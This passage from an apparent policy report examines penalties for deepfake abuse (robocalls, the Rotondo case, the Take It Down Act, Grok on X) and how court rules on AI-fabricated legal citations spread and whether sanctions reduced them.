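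According to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024), Kramer said he wanted to show the dangers of AI in campaigns. Even if that was true, he knew from the start that his material was fake, unlike Schwartz in *Mata*. A warning would also have been useless for this election, which was two days away. The final fine came almost six weeks before the November election, early enough for other consultants to hear about it.

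### A man who ignored the notices

Australia's eSafety Commissioner began more gently with Anthony Rotondo, who posted sexual deepfakes of Australian women on a website that specialised in them. The Online Safety Act 2021 bans posting an intimate image of an Australian resident without consent, even if the image only appears to show that person. The commissioner can order whoever posted it to take reasonable steps to have it removed within 24 hours.

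According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), Rotondo had already posted six of the images in the case when the commissioner emailed him a removal notice for two of them on May 5, 2023. He replied that evening that he did not live in Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". He posted another image two days later and had added six in total by May 27. The new images showed two people who had not appeared in the earlier ones. He later admitted that some of his posts were retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. He posted the last image four days after the commissioner sent him two fines of A$3,300, which he didn't pay.

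The commissioner sued on October 19, soon after Rotondo arrived in Australia on holiday. Police arrested him on October 27 over other matters. About a week later he gave the commissioner's staff his login details so they could delete the images. Custody evidently influenced him more than the notices or the small fines had. The large penalty came almost two years later.

Under that penalty, Rotondo had to pay more for each image he posted in defiance of the notice. The five images from 2022 cost him A$15,000 each and one from March 2023 cost him A$18,500, both about 13.5 percent of the maximum, which had risen in between. Each image he posted after the notice cost him A$35,000, about 25 percent of the maximum.

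Rotondo's penalty for delay was much lower, at A$20,000 for ignoring the removal notice for 175 days. That is about A$114 a day, when the law allowed at least A$137,500 a day. A rate that low does little to discourage the stalling that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. However, the judge had to avoid an oppressive total and accepted that Rotondo was not well-resourced. Raising a fine beyond what a person can ever pay also adds little deterrence.

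### A year to prepare

A platform with a new duty may need time to build a reporting system and hire people to run it, whereas Rotondo could comply immediately. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, and the FTC (2026) began enforcing the Act's rules for platforms a year later. Platforms must offer a way to request the removal of real or fake intimate images shared without consent. After a request, they have 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies they know of.

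In the week before the Take It Down Act's May 19 deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to major platforms, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. On May 20, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Using a template letter, the FTC told each company that its staff had reason to believe the company was not complying. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per offence. If each ignored removal request counts as a separate offence, a platform that ignored 1,000 could owe about $53 million.

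A grace period with a fixed end gives every platform the same warning, and the agency doesn't have to work out in advance who needs one. But victims had to wait a year before they could rely on the 48-hour rule. Firms also have less reason to meet the deadline if nothing happens to those that miss it. The FTC does not appear to have fined a platform under the Act yet. In September 2026 it was still explaining to victims how to report platforms that ignored them, and it planned a December event about the Act for librarians.

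The European Union also delayed its ban on nudification tools. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the ban took effect on December 2. It covers AI systems meant to make sexual images of children or of people without their consent, and systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. Companies with general image generators may well need several months to build and test such measures, but the delay is harder to justify for companies whose products exist to make these images.

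### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used it to digitally undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By January 15, X had said that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom had not fined X, but it can impose fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block a site. The episode resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's account of "benign big guns", but it is weak evidence for their theory because X was also under heavy public criticism and the claim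 of a fix came from X itself. Digital Policy Alert notes that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts it controlled.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which the regulator last updated in October, provides better evidence. Ofcom itself discovered that accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could sometimes open pornography behind X's age gate. It told X, which fixed the fault immediately. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that others had made, so public anger over Grok is a less likely explanation for the quick repair.

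Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without making a finding. Scholz's model supports such leniency. But a platform that can fix a fault without penalty after the regulator points it out has little reason to look for faults itself.

Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding on the sexual images after nine months. Vergnolle reports that the European Commission's case had no outcome by December 3 either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks, which is similar to the self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite would start with. X published three annual reports without assessing Grok, and in one of them it called the spread of sexual images of children a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it was either part of X's service or a related system. Self-assessment is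 an unreliable first step if a company can choose which products to leave out.

Cases under this law can take years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings in December 2026. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, which could reach 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. If the Grok case moves at the same pace, it will not reach preliminary findings before mid-2028.

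### Ignorance, carelessness or deceit

Grace periods help most when firms do not know about a rule or are not yet equipped to follow it. Careless firms may do nothing until the last moment, and firms that intend harm can continue in the meantime. In September 2026, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to add measures against intimate images and deepfakes. That reminder would matter most to firms that had put off the work.

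A warning to a single firm suits carelessness better, because it identifies the fault and shows the firm that the regulator is watching. Ofcom's message about X's age gate worked this way. But the regulator has to find the fault first, and other companies may learn nothing from a letter to one. The nudify companies probably learned little from the FTC's letters after a year's notice, but any that carry on will struggle to plead ignorance.

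An immediate fine makes more sense for deliberate deceit. Kramer already knew what he was doing, so he would have learned nothing useful from a letter. A soft first step can also lead to more harm, as it did when Rotondo responded to one by targeting more people. A fine on May 5 might not have stopped him either, since he ignored the fines he received less than three weeks later.

Agencies often can't tell at first whether someone is careless or defiant. Sending a notice with a 24-hour deadline takes little effort and helps them find out. In Rotondo's case, the notice also later helped the court to show that he had broken the law deliberately. But the next step has to follow quickly. Rotondo's reply showed within hours that he was defiant, yet the commissioner did not sue for more than five months.

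### The maker, the platform or the developer

The people who make harmful deepfakes are usually the most to blame, and they can face more than fines. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year prison term for James Strahler. His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is weak evidence of the penalty for a deepfake alone.

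Cases against individuals are also slow. The Rotondo case concerned 12 images and took more than two years. No agency could deal with tens of thousands of Grok images through cases like this, but one change to Grok could affect everyone who used it on X.

Platforms are easier to find than their users and more likely to have money, and fining them gives them a reason to watch for abuse. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted Kramer's calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). Lingo said it had played no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules. Even so, a penalty of that size gives phone companies a reason to check who is using their networks before a call reaches any voter.

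Victims help detect violations of the Take It Down Act because they have a strong incentive to report images that platforms leave up. This costs the FTC little, but it only works once victims know that an image exists. Platforms must pay staff to review removal requests, and a platform that fears a large fine may remove lawful images without checking them.

Developers can prevent harm earlier. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block a request before an image exists, even if the user never intends to post it. But it is hard to write a rule that covers harmful tools without banning legitimate ones. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such tools but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.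 A state facing such a lawsuit may have to spend money defending its law before it can enforce it against anyone.

British law leaves gaps in Ofcom's power over chatbots and their developers. In February 2026, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the X investigation, so it could pursue X but not the chatbot's developer. According to the law firm Katten, the Online Safety Act does not cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The EU's ban applies directly to developers and depends on whether they took reasonable safety measures, so a careful developer can keep selling a tool that someone might misuse.

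### Unpaid fines and changed conduct

Providers may not pay even a well-aimed fine. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's online safety director, reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, which is less than 2 percent of the total. At that rate, a £730,000 fine has an expected cost of less than £15,000, even if Ofcom is certain to impose it.

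The rate should improve, because most of these providers were small services based overseas. Griffiths thinks larger companies are more likely to pay, and they often have assets in Britain that Ofcom could pursue. Ofcom has also started work to recover its overdue fines.

The closest case to a company responding to a fine comes from outside synthetic media. In September 2026 Ofcom announced that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as it received a £730,000 fine, including £30,000 for failing to answer an information request. The threat of blocking may have mattered more than the money. Under current law, Ofcom can seek a blocking order only while a breach continues, not because a fine is unpaid. An overseas site can therefore break the rules until Ofcom acts, then comply, ignore the fine and stay online. Griffiths wants Parliament to consider allowing blocking orders for non-payment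 too, which would strengthen the incentive to comply before Ofcom intervenes.

For synthetic media, there is no good evidence that penalties have changed anyone's conduct. X and Rotondo both changed course before any large penalty. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* mentions that the website Rotondo used has shut down, but does not attribute this to the case. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who gave expert evidence against Rotondo, told the court that people may be deterred if they know that posting deepfakes is illegal and likely to be punished. The judge accepted her opinion, which fits Becker's theory but does not measure what happened after a penalty.

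A broader study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), classified the reported responses in 6,893 entries about AI incidents, including legal and regulatory action, but did not examine whether those responses reduced harm or prevented a repeat. Once the FTC first fines a platform, it could learn more by comparing how many ignored removal requests victims reported on its complaints site before and after the fine. It would have to allow for publicity, which would probably prompt more victims to complain.

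## How notices, rules and penalties spread from court to court

A court deciding how to respond to fabricated citations can look at what other courts have done. Policy diffusion occurs when one body's adoption of a rule makes others more likely to adopt it. The spread of a rule would be some evidence that it works if courts chose rules that had already reduced fabrications elsewhere, but not if they copied whatever was in the news.

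### Four mechanisms

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied how antismoking laws spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They tested four mechanisms, each with a different measure.

| Mechanism | Why a city responds to others | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The law worked elsewhere | Share of the state's population living in cities that have the law |
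| Economic competition | Neighbours' laws affect its trade | Population of nearby cities without the law, divided by the city's own |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a leading city | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the law |
| Coercion | A higher government constrains it | Whether the state has its own law, and whether that law bars local ones |

Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. A child who avoids a stove after seeing someone get burned on it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

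Competition can discourage a city from acting. If a small town and a neighbouring city five times its size both allow smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 on the competition measure and the city 0.2, because the town would lose more trade for its size if it alone banned smoking.

Shipan and Volden used all the measures to model statistically the chance that a city without a law would pass one in a given year, and they found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, which makes sense if cities copy a leader quickly or not at all. Evidence that a law works, by contrast, stays useful for years. Smaller cities imitated more and learned less, probably because they had fewer professional staff.

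Shipan and Volden's learning measure captures the opportunity to learn rather than learning itself. They thought it a fair substitute because cities seldom repealed antismoking laws and research had shown that the laws worked. Court rules on AI meet neither condition. Courts have already withdrawn several, and there is no good evidence yet that any of them reduces fabricated citations.

### From single judges to whole states

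The New York Times reported on *Mata* on May 27, 2023. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) describes six orders that courts issued over the following month.

| Date | Court | What filers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| May 30 | Judge Starr, Texas | Certify that AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a person would check what it drafted |
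| June 6 | Judge Baylson, Pennsylvania | Disclose any use of AI and certify that every citation was accurate |
| June 8 | Judge Fuentes, Illinois | Name the AI tool and say how they had used it |
| June 8 | Judge Vaden, US Court of International Trade | Identify the program and the passages it drafted, and certify that its use had not leaked confidential business information |
| June 23 | Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | Say how they had used AI |
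| June 26 | Supreme Court of Yukon | Name the tool and its purpose |

The Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Some lawyers called this unnecessary and others too weak, according to coverage collected in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that the court dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers insisted that existing rules were enough. Also in 2024, however, the federal court for western North Carolina told lawyers to certify with every brief that AI had not helped to prepare it.

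A practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force since February 2025, forbids using generative AI to write affidavits, witness statements and other evidence meant to reflect what a witness knows. Experts need the court's permission to use it in their reports. Lawyers may use it for written arguments if they verify that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The Civil Justice Council in England later made a similar distinction between evidence and argument.

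By spring 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify that their documents were accurate. On May 28, in *In re* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida called these orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of duties, and replaced them with a single rule. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not AI was involved. Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal, and lower courts may no longer impose their own AI disclosure or certification duties. *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) shows that the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida had already withdrawn its order by June 1.

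The Supreme Court of Texas proposed something similar on June 26. Under its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), a signature would mean that the signer had verified the filing and that its citations, quotations and holdings were not fabricated. The court said the rule was not meant for disputes over how to interpret real cases, which should protect lawyers who argue for an unusual reading.

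California has relied more on professional discipline. In August 2025 its supreme court told the State Bar to consider moving parts of its practical guidance on AI into the rules of professional conduct. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would state that a lawyer's duty of candour includes checking that no cited authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies for their firms. According to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the second round of public comment closed in August 2026, and the State Bar had not adopted the changes by October.

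In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court with a rule of this kind. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation, and that the court can impose penalties from the start of 2027.

### Reminders, disclosures, certificates and bans

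The mildest orders only remind people of duties they already have. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel tells parties that they are responsible for the truth of their filings whoever or whatever wrote them. If errors appear to come from AI, the panel strikes the document and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected one. This removes false citations quickly, but a party that expects to be able to correct a filing without penalty has little reason to check it beforehand.

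Disclosure duties and verification certificates are often confused, and Judge Baylson's order included both. Disclosure helps the court see where to look more closely, while a certificate attests that the material has been checked. In Colorado, *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing to include a statement on whether generative AI was used, signed by everyone who helped to draft it. A missing statement is therefore a visible breach, unlike under the Canadian Federal Court's notice.

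Reminders are much more common than bans. In October 2026, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* had 479 entries labelled as suggesting caution, 190 as requiring disclosure or verification, and five as prohibiting AI. These figures don't show how many courts have rules, because the tracker also covers individual rulings, such as Judge Wang's October 2025 warning to a self-represented litigant, and a single entry can carry several labels. Only 51 entries carry the label for AI used in research, compared with 874 for filings and drafting, although the failure in *Mata* was in the research.

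Law360's tracker is narrower, listing only federal judges' orders on the use of AI in their courts. It leaves out state courts and rulings on particular filings. Law360 reported only "a handful" of new orders and guidelines from federal judges in part of 2025, which suggests that the early rush had slowed.

### The objections of 2023, and the replies

Grossman and colleagues, including the retired federal judge Paul Grimm, objected to the first orders within weeks. The orders differed, so lawyers had to check each judge's requirements in every case or risk a sanction. Some were also vague, and a lawyer who edited a brief with Grammarly or used a legal database with AI features could not be sure whether to disclose it. The group worried that the orders would discourage people without lawyers from using tools that could help them, and would reveal lawyers' working methods to their opponents.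 They thought existing rules already forbade the misconduct and deterred it at least as well as the orders did. They recommended court-wide rules, adopted after public comment, and plain advice about AI on court websites.

Judge Baylson replied, correctly, that he was "not banning AI", but people may avoid a lawful tool if using it attracts suspicion. Judge Fuentes came closer to accepting the criticism. He withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it, calling it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

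Critics have largely won the argument that the orders cause confusion, since Florida's supreme court gave the same reason for replacing its circuits' orders. Their fear that orders would discourage people from using helpful AI is harder to assess. The Canadian Federal Court's experience suggests that a disclosure duty may mainly lead people to keep quiet about using AI.

The critics were also right that courts could punish people without new rules. The Tenth Circuit imposed a $1,000 penalty on Kusmin Amarsingh nine months before it adopted its rule. But people may not realise how an existing duty applies to a new tool. Amarsingh told the court that she had assumed ChatGPT's citations were accurate, partly because so many lawyers used such tools, according to Colorado Politics (2026). A certificate might have made her check them. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, defended the rule on similar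 grounds, telling Reuters that lawyers already had to verify their filings but some were not doing so with AI material.

The Tenth Circuit's rule also lets judges strike the document or treat the affected argument as abandoned, both of which are milder than dismissal. The second suits fabricated citations because it removes any advantage the filer hoped to gain from them and leaves the rest of the appeal intact.

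Certification requirements do not stop every lawyer from misusing AI. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research USA* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found that the lawyers had breached Rule 11 and the court's own guidelines on AI disclosure and certification.

### How penalties spread

Judges look to earlier sanctions when choosing their own, although one trial judge's sanction does not bind another. In December 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected a discrimination appeal and gave the appellant's misuse of generative AI as an alternative ground for dismissing it. The judges noted that others could cite the order for its persuasive value, though it was not binding precedent.

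Oregon's charge per error has spread from state court to federal court. The federal judge in *Couvrette* took his formula from the Oregon Court of Appeals, although he did not have to follow a state court on this. An existing rate is attractive because the judge does not have to defend a figure chosen from scratch, and because it makes penalties more consistent from one lawyer to the next.

That does not mean the rate, apparently $500 per fake case, is right. At the 5 percent risk in the earlier worked example, the expected penalty for one fake case is $25, half the price of the cheapest check. Unless a bad brief typically contains two or more fakes, the rate gives lawyers no financial reason to check.

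Judges who learn about penalties from one another's opinions read only about the lawyers whom earlier fines did not deter, so any fine will seem too low to them. This could push penalties steadily upward, though so far it has affected the harshest penalties more than the typical fine.

### Copying what worked, or what was visible

All four American orders from 2023 came before June 22, when Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, so the judges who issued them had no results to learn from. They were reacting to a widely reported embarrassment, and some were probably following each other.

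Shared wording is more direct evidence of copying. Judge Starr's order gave ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Bard as examples of generative AI. Judge Wang's order, two and a half years later, names ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Gemini, the new name for Bard. The Florida and Texas texts match even more closely. In almost identical sentences, both courts say that they do not intend to comment on existing powers of sanction "by negative implication or otherwise". Both list the same six sanctions in the same order, although the Texas court attributes its list to its own discovery rule. Florida's rule had been in force for 11 days when Texas published its draft, so a drop in fabrications under that rule cannot be why Texas chose the wording.

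A court can copy another court's wording after deciding for itself to act. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *SCAC Meeting Materials August 16 2024* (2024) include a memo on possible AI amendments, almost two years before the proposal. Texas also added a requirement that judges try lesser sanctions before contempt, striking a filing or dismissal, or explain why lesser sanctions would not be enough. This requirement, which Florida's rule lacks, is close to the enforcement pyramid.

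Many later adopters had seen AI-fabricated material in their own courtrooms. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) quoted a lawyer's admission to Judge Wang that he had run a motion through AI without checking its citations. Her standing order took effect that December. She probably issued it because of that experience and drew on Judge Starr's order for the wording. The federal court for eastern Texas likewise tightened its rule because of "an increasing number" of unchecked AI filings, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. If many courts face the same problem at once, they may adopt similar rules without influencing each other. Shipan and Volden controlled for local conditions to avoid mistaking this for diffusion.

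Courts seem to have learned something about which rules are workable. The Florida and Texas rules apply to everyone who signs a filing and do not require anyone to decide what counts as AI, which resolves two of the 2023 objections. But this lesson is about how burdensome a rule is, and it offers little evidence about whether the rule prevents fabrications.

Coercion explains what happened within Florida, where the state's highest court barred local rules, much as some states barred cities from passing antismoking laws. Competition explains very little, because few people would choose a different court just to avoid signing a certificate. Some courts may also have adopted rules because doing so had come to seem proper. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) calls this emulation. Courts mostly copied what they could see other courts doing and improved the drafting as they went.

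### A comparison of early and late adopters

If fifty courts copy one judge's order, their agreement adds little to the evidence that the order works. Comparing a court before and after it adopts a rule doesn't give much stronger evidence. A court that acts after an unusually bad few months will probably see fewer fakes in the next few, even if the rule has no effect. Growing use of AI could also hide a real benefit by increasing the number of fakes.

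Comparing courts that adopted early with courts that adopted late would deal with much of this. The estimated effect of a rule is

(change in early courts) − (change in late courts over the same period).

Suppose that fabrications rose from 10 to 14 per 1,000 briefs in courts that adopted a rule early, and from 10 to 18 in courts that did not yet have one. The difference between the two increases is 4 − 8 = −4, which suggests that the rule prevented about four fabrications per 1,000 briefs. The rule would seem to have failed if we looked only at the early courts, because fabrications rose there too.

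Florida would be a good place to try this. Before June 15, 2026, several circuits had AI orders and others had none, but all share the same state law and supreme court. Researchers could first compare the two groups during the period when only one had orders. After June 15, every circuit had the same rule, so if such rules work, the circuits without earlier orders should have started to close the gap.

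Counting sanctions or reported fakes could mislead the researchers, because a new rule may prompt judges to look harder and so make the problem seem worse. They should instead draw filings at random from each circuit, before and after, and check every citation themselves. Software can do most of the checking for nonexistent cases, but a person would have to read a smaller sample for misstated holdings. If 1 percent of briefs contain an invented case and the rule halves that, a study would need about 11,000 briefs in each of the four groups (early and late circuits, before and after) to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if briefs from the same circuit tend to resemble each other.

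Three problems would remain:

- Circuits may have acted early because fakes were increasing there. Researchers should check that the two groups were following similar trends before the first orders.
- Lawyers often work in more than one circuit. If an order in one makes them careful everywhere, the comparison will understate its effect. Self-represented litigants usually have a case in only one place, so they would provide a cleaner test.
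- The circuits' orders included sanctions as well as disclosure and certification. A fall in fabrications would not reveal which part had worked.

Federal trial courts offer another test because they usually assign cases to judges at random. In a district where only some judges have a standing order on AI, chance largely decides which lawyers and litigants face one. A study would need many judges with and without such orders, because judges who write them may also be known for checking citations, and that reputation alone could make lawyers more careful.

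## Whether fabricated citations fell as penalties rose

Most claims about whether penalties work rest on a running count of decisions about AI-fabricated material, which is much cruder evidence than a comparison of courts. Several judges raised their fines because new cases kept appearing, and Rodriguez likewise concluded that sanctions had not deterred lawyers. In 2026 the count began to fall. We can't tell much about penalties from either the rise or the fall without knowing who is in the count, how many filings they made and how many fakes nobody caught.

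### What the count includes

The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material made up by AI, and excludes those in which only an opponent alleged it. As exceptions, Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he describes as a judgment call.

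The database therefore misses every fake that nobody noticed, and any that a lawyer withdrew or a judge ignored without a written decision. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He considers his coverage of the United States particularly strong because court information is more accessible there.

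Other methods find far fewer cases. For *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu and Hutson searched the US government's repository of federal opinions in April 2026 for those that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. About 127 of the opinions they judged relevant concerned AI in legal proceedings. That same month, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that Charlotin's database had about 800 American cases. Some of the gap exists because the search excluded state courts. Judges' wording probably accounts for more of it, because many entries in the database record the use of AI only as "implied", and a keyword search would miss an opinion in which the judge criticizes fictitious cases without mentioning AI.

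Charlotin also developed a citation checker, which sometimes finds fabricated citations that a court did not identify. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, decided in January 2026, the judge did not establish whether a litigant's brief contained fakes. Charlotin notes that his checker found at least two. As such tools spread, the count can rise without any change in what people file.

About two-thirds of the cases in April were American. Differences in access to court records make it unsafe to compare the United States, where penalties came early, with England, where courts began with guidance. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British list that reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee, a barrister, had known of only two or three cases in February 2025. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that it does not give error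 rates for different groups.

### A fall that late entries could shrink

The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The total reached 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Demir gives 2,203 for October, and Robert gives 2,334 for November 23.

Robert also breaks 2026 down by quarter: 462 cases in the first, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. In April, Charlotin told OPB that the rate was still increasing.

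Some of the decline probably appears only because Charlotin often finds decisions months after courts issue them. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only about 712 when 2025 ended, so it was missing roughly a quarter of the decisions it now lists for that period. The May total was also too low. If decisions came evenly through the second quarter, by May 17 courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now listed, some 175 more than the database showed that day.

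The third quarter had 86 fewer cases than the first, and the fourth would have needed about 160 more by November 23 to match the first quarter's daily pace. Late additions about as large as May's would close either gap but not both, while additions about as large as December's would nearly close both. The rapid growth of 2025 has therefore ended, and the decline is probably real.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline. He also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in the United States in 2025, and known fakes are few by comparison. But undetected fakes could easily outnumber the known ones. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could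 Be Coming To State Courts*. If one in a thousand contained a fake, state courts alone would have 12,500 such cases, more than five times the database's worldwide total.

### Most people in the count faced only a warning

Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded the American cases in October 2025 and found 114 that involved lawyers and 160 that involved self-represented litigants (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). Self-represented litigants were still the majority worldwide in November 2026, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In Lee's British list, they make up 64 percent of entries and lawyers 18 percent, with the rest mixed or unclear.

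Courts treat self-represented litigants and lawyers very differently. An early 2026 version of Charlotin's database includes 44 American decisions dated January 9 to 23. Twenty-five involved self-represented litigants, of whom 16 received a warning and only two had to pay anything. Of the 18 that involved lawyers other than prosecutors, only four ended in a warning alone. Other lawyers faced a disciplinary referral or had to tell their clients what they had done, and one costs order was for $7,000. The sample is small, covering only two weeks, and some of the judges had not finished dealing with the matter. Still, it suggests that the higher penalties of 2025 and 2026 fell mostly on a minority of the people in the database, so we should not expect the total number of cases to show whether those penalties worked.

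Comparing the two groups is more informative. Better models should reduce fake citations from everyone, whereas heavier penalties should mainly reduce those from lawyers, who have a licence to lose and are more likely to hear about other people's fines. If penalties were working, lawyers' share of cases should shrink. It was 42 percent in Pfefferkorn's download and 43 percent in the January decisions, counting one prosecutor.

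That is a discouraging but weak sign, because the January sample is small and the total began to fall only later. Anyone can download Charlotin's data and repeat the comparison for the rest of 2026, but they would have to allow for differences in how quickly each group is adopting AI. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

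### More filings, more checking and late decisions

Even within one group, a rising count does not prove that deterrence failed. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabricated citation × share of those that someone catches.

Penalties are meant to reduce the share of filings that contain a fabricated citation. In the invented example below, that share halves while AI use and detection both grow.

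| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 200 | 400 |
| Share of those that someone catches | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 80 |

The number of AI-assisted filings quadruples and each is half as likely to contain a fabricated citation, so the number of filings with one doubles. Opponents and judges also catch twice as large a share of them, so the recorded cases quadruple. A judge who saw only the bottom row would think that penalties had failed completely.

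The delay between filing and decision also makes it harder to tell which penalty worked. Suppose that people file 100 fakes a month that courts will catch, and that each leads to a decision six months later. On January 1 a widely reported penalty halves the number of new fakes. Courts will still issue 100 decisions a month until the end of June, and the drop will appear only in July. By then judges may have decided that the first penalty failed and imposed a heavier one, which will get the credit for the drop. Six months is a realistic delay. One of the filings that the Upper Tribunal in London dealt with in November 2025 dated from March.

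Researchers can correct for this. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, had a similar problem measuring how long lawsuits last, because the recent cases that have already ended are mostly the short ones. They gave every case the same observation period and left out those too recent to have completed it. For fabricated citations, researchers would group cases by the date of the filing, count only decisions made within, say, a year, and leave out filings less than a year old.

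A falling count of fabricated citations may not mean that fewer were filed, because judges may tire of writing about them or lack the time to look for them. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a Texas judge quoted by Bloomberg Government, wrote in July 2025 that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". On the other hand, if the number of AI-assisted filings kept growing in 2026 while fabrications fell, the rate of fabrications per filing must have fallen more steeply than the count.

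### How fast AI-assisted filing has grown

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares US federal civil filings before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Self-represented people brought an average of 4,152 suits per quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, a 55 percent increase, while suits brought by lawyers fell by 3 percent. The timing suggests that AI caused the increase but does not prove it.

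Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. The share containing AI text rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022.

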